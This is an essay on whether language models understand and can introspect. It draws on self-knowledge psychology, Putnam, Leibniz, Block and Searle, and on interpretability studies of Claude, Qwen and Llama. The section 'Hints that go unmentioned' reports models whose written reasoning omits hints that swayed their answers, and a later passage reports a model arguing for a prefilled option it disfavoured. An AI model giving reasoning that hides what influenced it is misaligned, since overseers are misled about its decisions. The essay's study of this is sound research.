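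People can often report what they noticed, what they were trying to do and what steps they took, especially if asked right away. They are much worse at saying what made an idea occur to them or which small feature of a situation influenced them, and they have almost no access to how their perception and memory work. *Self-Knowledge* (2003), a review of the research, distinguishes this lack of access from cases where people have a motive to keep something from themselves. A man who hides his envy from himself might come to admit it, but he can't learn how he judges distances by being more honest with himself.

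Understanding a sentence is mostly like perception and memory. A reader can report that she took "bat" to mean the animal, and perhaps that the word "cave" helped, but not how she got from the letters to the meaning. So it is largely true that people do not know how they understand what they say, even though they know their own choices better than Nisbett and Wilson suggested. This does not count against their understanding of the sentence unless understanding requires this sort of self-knowledge.

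### Zips, helicopters and the illusion of depth

The reply from partial grasp uses a different finding, about how well people understand the world. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. They gave a third rating after answering a question that required real knowledge, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. The ratings fell as people discovered how little they could explain. When the participants read an expert's explanation and rated what they now understood, the ratings went back up, so they had not just lost confidence in general.

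Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People have it about natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows as well as machines. But Mills and Keil (2004) note in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately. People who think they can bake a cake or name the capital of France are usually right, but they overestimate how well they can explain how their sewing machine makes a stitch, perhaps because they can see its parts and have used it for years.

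Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that trying to explain one thing also leads people to lower their ratings of how well they understand something unrelated. If so, people cannot be lowering their ratings only because they have found particular gaps in what they know about a zip. They may also be learning more generally how easily they overrate themselves. Under either explanation, the original overestimate would be real.

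*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists, like other people, mistake the sense of understanding something for actually understanding it. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. He attributes the success of science partly to scientists' skill at using other people's knowledge.

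This somewhat weakens the argument that a chatbot's confident mistakes prove it understands nothing. People also feel sure they understand things they can't explain, and nobody concludes from a poor explanation of helicopters that the speaker has no idea what a helicopter is. However, the participants in these studies noticed their ignorance once they tried to explain, usually without anyone pointing out their mistakes. A critic could reasonably ask whether a machine does the same.

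The studies also don't show that people understand almost nothing. Keil (2003) says in *Folkscience* that people have sparse frameworks of expectations, which limit the explanations they make up on the spot. A woman who can't explain a helicopter's controls still knows that the spinning blades hold it up, so she wouldn't expect it to keep flying without them. She also knows that a pilot or a mechanic could tell her more. Keil thinks people manage with such limited knowledge because they are good at judging who knows what.

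### Putnam's elms and beeches

In 1975, Putnam used his own inability to tell elms from beeches to explain how words get their meaning. He would have described either one as a large tree that loses its leaves in autumn. Since he associated the same description with both words, the description could not be what made "elm" refer to elms and "beech" refer to beeches.

Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people buy and wear gold, but only a few can tell it from a good imitation, and the others rely on those few when it matters. Similarly, a patient who has a mistaken idea of what arthritis is can still ask her doctor about the right disease when she asks whether she has arthritis.

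Putnam thought that speakers need some knowledge of the things they talk about. He imagined someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. There would be little point in discussing tigers with him. English speakers expect anyone who uses the word "tiger" to know roughly what tigers look like, though they expect much less of someone who uses "elm".

Putnam's elm example shows only that his word "elm" referred to elms, not that he understood them. People who defend machines by pointing out how little humans know sometimes mistakenly treat it as a case of understanding with almost no knowledge.

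Deference also depends on somebody knowing better. If everyone were in Putnam's position, nobody could correct him when he called a beech an elm, and it is hard to see what would make the two words differ in meaning. Putnam could use "elm" to mean elms because botanists understood them. So people can collectively understand a subject well even though each person's understanding is partial.

A language model can probably list the differences between elms and beeches, such as the lopsided base of an elm leaf, far better than Putnam could. Critics who deny that the model understands elms usually object that reciting facts is not understanding, or that its words have no connection to any tree, rather than that it knows too few facts. Putnam's limited knowledge of trees doesn't answer either objection.

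### Whether partial grasp counts in a machine's favour

Popescu-Belis asked whether people don't also frequently produce errors and hallucinations. They do, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single bad mistake shows a complete lack of understanding. By that standard, the woman who can't explain how a helicopter flies forwards would not understand helicopters at all, and most of us would understand very little.

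But a machine with similar gaps doesn't necessarily have a similar partial understanding. Understanding comes in degrees, including none at all. Searle understood some German and no Chinese, and pointing out his many mistakes in German would not have shown that he understood a little Chinese.

Equal error rates don't show that an AI system understands a subject as well as a person does, because a system can get the same score with some understanding or with none. Suppose two apprentices take a long true-or-false exam about wiring. One understands enough about wiring to answer a fifth of the questions and guesses the rest. She can expect to get half her guesses right, for a total of 20% + 40% = 60%. The other knows nothing about wiring but has noticed that the examiner tends to make true statements longer than false ones, and he also gets 60% by always picking "true" for the long ones. The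 examiner could tell them apart by rewriting the questions so that length no longer predicted the answer, or by looking at which questions each of them got right. Knowing how often qualified electricians make mistakes would not help her judge either apprentice's understanding.

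## What language models can report about their own workings

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers, it confidently described a method that they had not found in the network. Psychologists cannot trace a shopper's choice of the right-most stockings through her brain, so they have to infer why she made it. Researchers with access to a model can record all of its internal activity and change any part of it. They can therefore check a model's account of itself more directly than psychologists can check a person's, although they still have to work out what the activity means.

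### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model gets from "36+59=" to 95. The model uses two paths at once. In the path that estimates the size of the sum, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. In the path that handles only last digits, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

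The team found these features by training a more readable network to imitate the original and tracing which of its features acted on which others. They then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because it is active for both 40 + 52 and 50 + 42. A feature for 6 + 9 appears as evenly spaced dots.

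The readable network is only an imitation, so the team also changed the activity in Claude itself. In one test, Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. A volume's year is its number plus 1959, and Claude predicted 1995. When the team replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998.

The team then asked the model what 36 + 59 was and, after it answered, how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The team also traced how it computed the sum in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the conversational setting had not made it switch to the school method.

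The model's explanation is partly right, since it does look up 6 + 9, but the team found no carrying. They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until it predicted sums correctly, which produced the two paths. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, which mostly describe carrying.

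The team's tools gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of what the model did, so it may have done some carrying that they missed. The question was also ambiguous. A teacher who asks a pupil "How did you get that?" often wants to see a valid method, and the model gave one. The case still shows that a model can describe a method clearly and correctly even when that description is not a good guide to what it did.

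### Hints that go unmentioned

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps are not always an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models some worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. They wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern, much as the shoppers credited the quality of the right-most stockings rather than their position.

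Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025 on models trained to reason in writing. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

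A model's written steps can be a good argument for its answer but a poor record of what led to it, because they can leave out an influence without stating anything false. Similarly, a student who hears her professor's opinion and then works through a question may write down only the working. All of it may be true, but it won't tell a reader why she changed her answer.

### Preferences and knowledge

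Models do better when the question is about their own preferences. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) used a design much like that of the study in which people chose between homes to rent. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between things such as flats, loans and holidays using randomly chosen weights, which might make natural light far more important than quiet. The training data contained choices but never stated the weights. When the researchers asked how much each attribute mattered, the models' answers followed the weights they had learned. Further training in reporting their weights made the models more accurate, even about choices that the researchers had not trained them to make.

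Nisbett and Wilson explained accurate human reports by saying that people rely on common beliefs. The random weights rule out that explanation for the model's reports, because nobody could work out from common beliefs about flats how much weight a model gave to light. The model could still have worked out its weights indirectly, by considering a few imaginary flats and checking which it would pick. People can learn about their tastes in this way too.

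Models can also report, within limits, on what they know. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it said that it could find no record of him. They traced this answer to features that make the model decline by default. Other features switch these off when a name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan. When the researchers turned up the features for familiar names, the model named a sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. So its admission of ignorance depended on an internal signal of how familiar the name was. But the reverse experiment partly failed, because turning up the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

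The results on language are less encouraging. In 2025 Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models which of two sentences was grammatical, or which word was likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to those sentences and words. If a model can look up its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. The researchers found no such advantage, although the models often judged the sentences correctly. The models resemble an English speaker who uses "any" correctly without knowing how she does it, though a speaker can usually tell which sentence sounds wrong to her.

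These results are compatible. A preference that guides many choices may be much easier to report than the exact probability of a word. The language study also tested mostly smaller models.

### Concepts planted in a model's activity

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could notice a pattern added to its internal activity. To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network. While adding the pattern, he asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about.

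When a concept was planted at the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed it and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. With nothing planted, none of the ordinary versions of Claude claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. The success rate is low, but a model that was only guessing would have raised some false alarms and would rarely have named the right concept.

Lindsey also tested less interesting explanations. Planting a concept might have made the model more likely to say yes to anything, but it did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The pattern might also have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to have detected a thought would have let it do so. To test this, he told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept. It still detected the planted one in 18% of 50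 trials.

The ability depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it gave a convincing report in 2 of 50 trials. He also warns that the model may have invented many of the details it gave along with the correct word, such as that a thought seemed "overly intense".

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen and Llama. Both models detected planted concepts and raised no false alarms. At the best layer, Qwen reported detecting something in 54% of its coherent answers. But it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple".

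The researchers conclude that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but not what it is. A model that correctly says "bread" does so because the planted pattern keeps pushing it towards that word as it answers. Two other results support this. When the researchers stopped planting the concept before Qwen began its answer, Qwen named it much less often. Having the models say the concept word before the question helped them name the concept more than it helped them notice one. The researchers compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was.

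Their controls are another reason for caution. At a setting that otherwise worked well, a planted concept made Qwen say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect its own planted thoughts more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald think part of the effect is genuine. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had a planted thought as to say that it had one itself.

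*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a later paper by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found detection, at moderate rates and with no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was best when the model was acting as the assistant that developers train it to be, which suggests that the later stages of training bring out this ability. There is more dispute about whether models can also identify what they detect. A study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggests that they can, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that the study does not clearly separate recognising a concept from being pushed to say it.

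### The activity a model can put into words

The human brain does many things that people cannot report, such as keeping the body upright. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, people can report a piece of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, which it can do with only a little information at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that something similar has developed in Claude.

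Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds patterns of activity that tend to make a model say a particular word, either now or later. Let h be the vector at some middle layer, and h_final the vector at the last layer. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would change h_final, and average the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

They multiply the current h by J and turn the result into scores for words, as the model itself does after its last layer. This gives a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to say. Averaging over many texts matters because a pattern might lead to "orange" in one text by accident. If it does so across many texts, the model is more likely to be able to put it into words when the occasion arises. In one test, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied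 a sentence about a painting. "Orange" topped the list at several layers, though the model wrote nothing about fruit.

They use the name "J-space" for the part of the activity that these patterns account for, and they tested whether the model's reports depend on it. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" was high on the list, and when they swapped its pattern for the rugby pattern, the model said "Rugby". They then used a different method to obtain patterns for whole concepts, and split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the pattern. Yet with both changes scaled to the same size, swapping the inside part brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

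The researchers claim that the rest of the activity handles much of the routine processing. In one experiment, they swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The network evidently also held the information in another form, which it used to write Spanish but not to name the language.

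Information can also guide the model without appearing in the J-space until someone asks about it. When Claude continued a text with lines of about 46 characters, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared on the list. When the team asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Gurnee and colleagues compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual parts of the brain can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing.

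The J-space also seems to hold steps in silent reasoning. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its list showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. This suggests an explanation for the 36 + 59 case. A model may be able to report a result such as 21 but not how it got 21 from 4 and 17, and may instead describe what it has read about addition. Nobody has tested this explanation on the model that claimed to carry the 1.

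When the team suppressed the strongest J-space patterns, Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions about facts but lost most of its ability to reason silently in two steps. It did much better on mathematical word problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. So written reasoning can help the model reach its answer, because the model can reread its earlier results, even if that reasoning leaves out a hint that influenced the answer.

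The method has some large gaps. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates those concepts. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who also cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. Anthropic built the models and ran the study, but there has been some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache both helped develop the brain theory behind Anthropic's account. They report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the team was still developing that account in May and June, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explanation of the method on Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

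Gurnee and colleagues tested how Claude describes its own experiences, without taking a position on whether it has any. When they suppressed part of the J-space, Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness lost most of their language of feeling and became mechanical. The same happened to its descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone she had not heard from in years. Claude's talk about its own feelings therefore seems to rely on the same activity as its talk about imaginary people's feelings. This weakens the case for treating Claude's talk about its own feelings as a report of something only it could know, but doesn't settle the matter, since people may also use their own feelings to imagine someone else's.

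### Human and machine confabulation

Two of these experiments resemble the card trick with the photographs. In one, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also planted the pattern for "bread" in Claude's internal activity before the word appeared, Claude often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for having thought of bread. Planting the pattern after the word did not have this effect. So Claude's answer seems to depend partly on its activity before the word appeared, much as a person might remember what she had been about to say.

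In the other, Gurnee and colleagues chose questions on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and started the model's answer with the option it did not prefer. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, as people did for faces they had not chosen. When the researchers instead started the answer with a factual mistake or an obviously wrong guess about somebody else's preference, the model argued for that statement only 3% of the time.

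However, just after the unwanted choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, although Claude did not object. Claude may have been going along with an answer that part of its processing marked as wrong. Confabulation, by contrast, is sincere by definition, and Johansson's participants appeared to believe what they said. Showing that a model invented an explanation is much easier than showing that it was sincere.

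People and language models may both explain their own behavior using a commonly held theory of why people do things. This similarity is weak evidence that their minds work alike, because models learned the theory from human writing and could repeat it even if they worked differently.

People also learn much of the theory from one another, so copying it does not by itself distinguish the model from them. The difference is that the theory describes people, as human writing about feelings does. Someone who says that she carried the 1 is usually right, because she learned to add by carrying and attended to each step. The same explanation from a model applies a theory of human arithmetic to a network that does arithmetic differently. We should expect a model's explanations to be wrong most often where its workings differ most from ours.

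### Whether to call any of this introspection

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan argued in 2025 that some reports by language models count as introspection in a minimal sense. To qualify, they said, a report must accurately describe an internal state that helped cause the report. They rejected a case in which a model described how it had written a poem, because nothing connected the description to the process that produced the poem. They accepted a case in which a model judged its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. The model wrote a short text, considered how odd it was, and correctly inferred whether the temperature was high or low.

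Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald replied that anyone could do this by reading the same text. They think introspection requires privileged access, meaning that a system can learn about its own state more reliably than an outsider could with the same effort or less. If a woman notices that her handwriting is shaky and concludes that she is nervous, she has learned something true about herself, but a friend looking over her shoulder could have learned it too. Song and colleagues also found that models asked for a crazy sentence tended to report a high temperature, whatever the actual setting was.

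The dispute is partly about what a word means, and both sides can agree on what happened in the temperature case. The stricter meaning is more useful for deciding whether to believe a model, because we don't need to ask the model about something an outsider could have worked out from the text. A result by Binder and colleagues meets this standard better. As Lederman and Mahowald describe it, one model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model that had trained on records of that behaviour.

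Lindsey sets out four requirements. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the internal state changes. The model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier output, which rules out the temperature case. It must also have registered that it is in the state, so that its report reflects more than a tendency to say a particular word. He admits that his experiments give only indirect evidence that the model meets this last requirement, and the Qwen and Llama results cast more doubt on it than on the other three.

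Such experiments also help with what Petruzella calls the credibility trap, in which any training that shapes what a model says about its inner states makes those statements suspect. Nobody trained Claude to say "bread" in one trial, and Lindsey knew the right answer because he had planted it. Researchers have no comparable check for a model's claim that it finds a problem interesting, because they do not know which activity, if any, would make the claim true.

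An accurate report is better evidence that a model has access to its own workings when the model could not have learned the answer from human writing. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had said that it estimated the sum at about 92 and separately worked out that the last digit was 5, that would have been good evidence, because hardly anyone explains addition that way. The same answer from a newer model would be much weaker evidence, because that model may have read about the experiment. Researchers would have to ask about a mechanism that nobody has published, or change the mechanism and see whether the model's explanation changes too.

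## What looking inside could settle in principle

Researchers can read every number in a language model, but philosophers disagree about whether looking inside a machine could ever show that it thinks. In 1714 Gottfried Leibniz argued that a visitor inside a thinking machine would find nothing to explain its thoughts. In 1981 Ned Block argued that a machine could converse perfectly with no intelligence, and that we could tell this from how it worked.

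### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology*, Leibniz asks us to imagine a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until we can walk into it like a mill. Inside we see parts acting on other parts, and nothing that explains a perception. He concludes that perception must belong to something simple, meaning without parts, and not to a machine.

Leibniz used "perception" to mean something closer to what people now call thought. He distinguished it from consciousness because he believed that people have many perceptions they are not aware of. So when he denied that machines have perception, he was denying them more than feelings.

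It is a long way from "a visitor would find no explanation" to "a machine cannot think". Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds two arguments that would cover the distance. Leibniz tried one of them on John Locke:

1. Nobody can conceive how sizes, shapes and motions could combine to produce thought.
2. Miracles aside, matter has only those powers that someone could in principle explain from its nature.
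3. Therefore matter does not think, unless God makes it think by a miracle.

Leibniz accepted the second premise because he thought God would not create a world with inexplicable connections in it. Even so, the argument works only if nobody could ever explain thought mechanically, and a visitor to the mill can report only that he doesn't see an explanation. Leibniz reasoned the same way about gravity. He could not conceive of a mechanical explanation, with bodies pushing one another, for how matter attracts other matter, so he denied that matter naturally has this power. Newton turned out to be right about gravity. As Duncan says, this doesn't prove that Leibniz was wrong about the mind, but it shows how hard it is to judge what nobody will ever explain.

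The other argument, from a letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, depends on Leibniz's definition of perception as the representation of many things in something without parts. A mill has parts, so by this definition it cannot perceive, whatever a visitor finds inside. But someone who thinks that machines might think has no reason to accept the definition. Duncan suggests that Leibniz himself based his conclusion on the definition and used the mill to persuade people who didn't accept it.

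### Block's conversation machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to answer sensibly, whatever anyone says. He described a machine that has this capacity and works as follows:

1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers writes out all those in which one speaker always answers sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would, and stores them on tape.
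2. A person types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
3. The person replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, can answer anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

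Block compares it to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for one grandmaster to move, makes the same move against the other, and copies the reply back to the first board. Anyone watching only one board would think he was a genius. Once we learn his method, his moves are no longer evidence that he plays well, even though the moves haven't changed.

Nobody could build Blockhead. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, so Blockhead would have to store (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a smaller version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with only one reply to each thing the person might say. But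 if the person types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree still ends in 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single imaginable exception can refute such a claim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to add a requirement that an intelligent system answer sensibly without an explosive search through possibilities. Block pointed out that adding this requirement means abandoning the view he was attacking, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

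No language model is large enough to be a complete Blockhead. If each of Llama-3-8B's eight billion weights takes 16 bits, the model has about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, or roughly one bit for every 8,000 of Block's sensible sentences, so it could not store a separate reply even to every opening remark. However, it might still combine a lot of memorised text with some simple tricks, and Block thought that such a hybrid might do as well in conversation as most people. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating the idea that models are mere Blockheads as a null hypothesis, a default to keep until evidence refutes it. They think the evidence does refute it, though they accept that models can also repeat long stretches of their training text.

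Leibniz and Block could both be right, in which case looking inside could show that a machine does not think but never that it does. Block ruled out one kind of process but did not require any other. He said it would be chauvinism to call Martians who behave just like us unintelligent just because their minds work quite differently. He thought Blockhead lacked a certain "richness" in how it handled information, but admitted that he couldn't say much about what this richness was.

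### The mill and the brain

Leibniz also applied his argument to brains. He told Bayle that even if our eyes could see the smallest parts of a body, we would not find the origin of perception there. A trace in the brain could not represent a thing more accurately than a mirror does, and a mirror doesn't perceive what it reflects. Leibniz could accept this result because he thought perception belongs to simple substances such as souls.

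A critic of AI who believes that she thinks with her brain cannot easily accept the argument that a system doesn't understand because it works by matrix multiplication. The reply from mechanism is that someone inside a working brain would see cells passing electrical and chemical signals to one another, which looks no more like understanding than matrix multiplication does. The philosopher William Lycan asked readers to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing in a person's sensory cortex. Surrounded by bouncing molecules, they might find it absurd that these events could be anyone's experience.

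The reply refutes the claim that a machine can't understand because there is only mechanism inside it. But Blockhead and toasters are mechanisms too, so to show that a language model understands, a defender would have to show that it shares with people whatever feature of their mechanism matters for understanding.

Block asked what he would say if people turned out to work exactly like his machine. He wasn't sure. If "intelligent" applies to whatever people do, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent. But he thought the question was like asking an atheist what he would say if he himself turned out to be God. The atheist can agree that God would then exist and still be an atheist. Block thought cognitive psychology already gave overwhelming evidence that people do not search through stored conversations.

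### The wrong level of description

A common answer to Leibniz is that his visitor looks for thought at the wrong level of description. A visitor inside a calculator large enough to walk through would see switches opening and closing, and might never guess that it was working out 7 × 8. She could recognize the multiplication only after learning which switches stood for which digits. Lycan thought that people make the same mistake when they imagine a robot run by thousands of little men and feel sure that it has no mind. In his view, they focus on the little men and overlook the robot as a whole.

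Scientists often move between levels like this. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and that none of these is the one true level. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by channels that open and close in the cell's surface. Williams and colleagues think the same is true of neural networks, and that the best description depends on what researchers want to do, such as control a model's output or predict how it will handle new cases.

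So a visitor's failure to see thought among the wheels is weak evidence that there is none, but it doesn't follow that he would find it at some higher level. Leibniz allowed that machines could produce wonderful things and denied only that they could perceive them, so he could accept everything about the calculator and still say that thinking is not like multiplying. Block objected to Lycan that replacing the crowd of little men with a single operator would remove the distracting bustle, yet the robot would seem just as mindless. But he agreed that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate and that it is dangerous to rely on them without asking where they come from.

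### Searle's causal powers

Searle answered the comparison with brains by arguing that the brain causes understanding, much as other organs cause other things, and that running a program is never enough to cause it. He concluded that the brain must produce understanding in some other way, and that any machine that understands needs causal powers equal to the brain's.

A description of the brain as a formal system specifies which states follow which, but not what the states are made of or what else they do. That omission could be serious. A computer could fit the same kind of description of a stomach without digesting anything. Block gives a more extreme example, a computer that simulates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It could make a robot type exactly what she would have typed, but Block thought the computer would arguably be calculating particle paths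 and not doing philosophy.

A critic can use Searle's point to resist the reply from mechanism. A brain and a computer may both be mechanisms, and even match under some abstract description, yet differ in whatever produces understanding. However, Searle considered it trivial that a machine needs powers equal to the brain's. His point doesn't identify those powers, and the chips that run a language model have causal powers too. A visitor to the brain wouldn't see the relevant powers any more than Leibniz's visitor saw thought. We believe that brains have them because we already know that people understand. Searle's reason for thinking that computers lack them is the Chinese room, so his rejoinder is only as strong as that argument.

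### "We know how it works, so it does not understand"

The critic in Catholic Insight's essay says of AI that "we know because we made it". Arguments of this kind usually leave out a premise. In full, they run:

1. A language model only multiplies matrices to predict the next token.
2. Nothing that only does this can understand.
3. Therefore a language model does not understand.

Millière and Buckner call the jump from the first step to the last the Redescription Fallacy. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony, because it is only a set of hammers that strike strings. They say the critic needs evidence for the second step, that a system of this kind lacks the capacity in question.

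The argument that a model only does arithmetic, and so cannot understand, depends on a second premise, that something that only does arithmetic cannot understand. The word "only" makes this premise easy to overlook. If "only" means just that everything a model does can be described as arithmetic, the first premise is true, but the second is far from obvious, since everything a brain does can also be described as cells exchanging signals. If "only" means that there is nothing more to say about how the arithmetic is organised, we cannot know the first premise just from having built the model, because training set its weights. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that knowing a model's task is to predict the next token tells us little about how it does so.

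Sometimes knowing how a machine works is a good reason to say that it doesn't understand. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. To produce its reply, the program ranked "father" above "everybody" and printed one of the responses stored for "father". The missing premise is easy to supply here, because a program that only matches key words to stock replies has no information about fathers. The argument depends on this particular mechanism, so it would not work against every machine whose workings we know.

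Explaining how something works is not enough to show that it doesn't understand. If it were, neuroscientists who explained how people understand sentences would have proved that people don't understand them. The fact that nobody can fully explain how a language model works is also no reason to think that it understands.

### What inspection could show about each objection

The main objections to machine understanding differ in how much anyone could learn about them by opening a model.

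| Objection | What inspection could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The answers come from the wrong process | Whether the model repeats stored text, relies on a superficial cue or follows a general procedure | How general a procedure must be to count as understanding |
| The model's words have no content | Which internal patterns track which things, and how the model uses them | Whether tracking and use make a pattern about anything |
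| Nothing connects its words to the world | Whether a word and a picture of the thing activate the same pattern | Whether this is the right kind of connection |
| The model has no experience | How information moves through the network, and what the model can report | Whether any such arrangement produces experience |

Inspection is most useful for testing the complaint that a model uses the wrong process, since this is a claim about what happens inside it. If researchers found something like Block's tape, they would confirm the complaint, at least for the task they studied. Finding only that a model works differently from a person would not confirm it, as the Martian example shows.

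Researchers can also find structure that a model doesn't have. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper on what language models can contribute to linguistics, warns that this may happen when the method is too expressive. For example, a probe powerful enough to work out the answer itself would succeed even if the model never had. Williams and colleagues recommend studying internal activity alongside behaviour, especially unusual cases and patterns of breakdown, because different methods tend to fail in different ways. Researchers also need some account of understanding before they can use even a reliable finding to answer the critic. Beckmann and Queloz think that results from inside models make it increasingly hard to see the models as mere imitators, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

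On the objection about content, Williams and colleagues distinguish a vehicle, the pattern of activity that carries information, from its content, which is what the pattern represents. Researchers can find a vehicle by experiment. But if they find a pattern that becomes active whenever a text mentions cats, and that makes the model write about cats when they strengthen it, they still need a theory of content to say whether it represents cats, cat-shaped things or just the word "cat". Searle could accept these results and say that the researchers had found another meaningless symbol.

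The objection that a network's words don't connect to the world is even harder to settle from inside, because part of any such connection lies outside the network. If two networks were identical, but one was trained on human writing and the other was produced by an accident in a factory, every probe and intervention would give the same results on both. Yet if words refer through their history, as in Putnam's "elm" example, the trained network's "elm" may refer to elms while the other network's refers to nothing. Researchers would have to look at where the networks came from to find that difference.

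How much researchers could learn about a model's experience by inspecting it depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If consciousness requires living tissue, models have none, and inspection is unnecessary. If it depends on how information moves between the parts of a system, as some theories hold, researchers could check whether a model has the right arrangement, and the work on Claude's J-space is relevant to this. But they would first need a reason to believe the theory. When scientists study people, they can compare brain activity with what those people say they experienced. They cannot yet use a model's statements about its experience in the same way, because they would need the theory to decide whether to believe those statements.

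## Whether models hold internal representations of what they talk about

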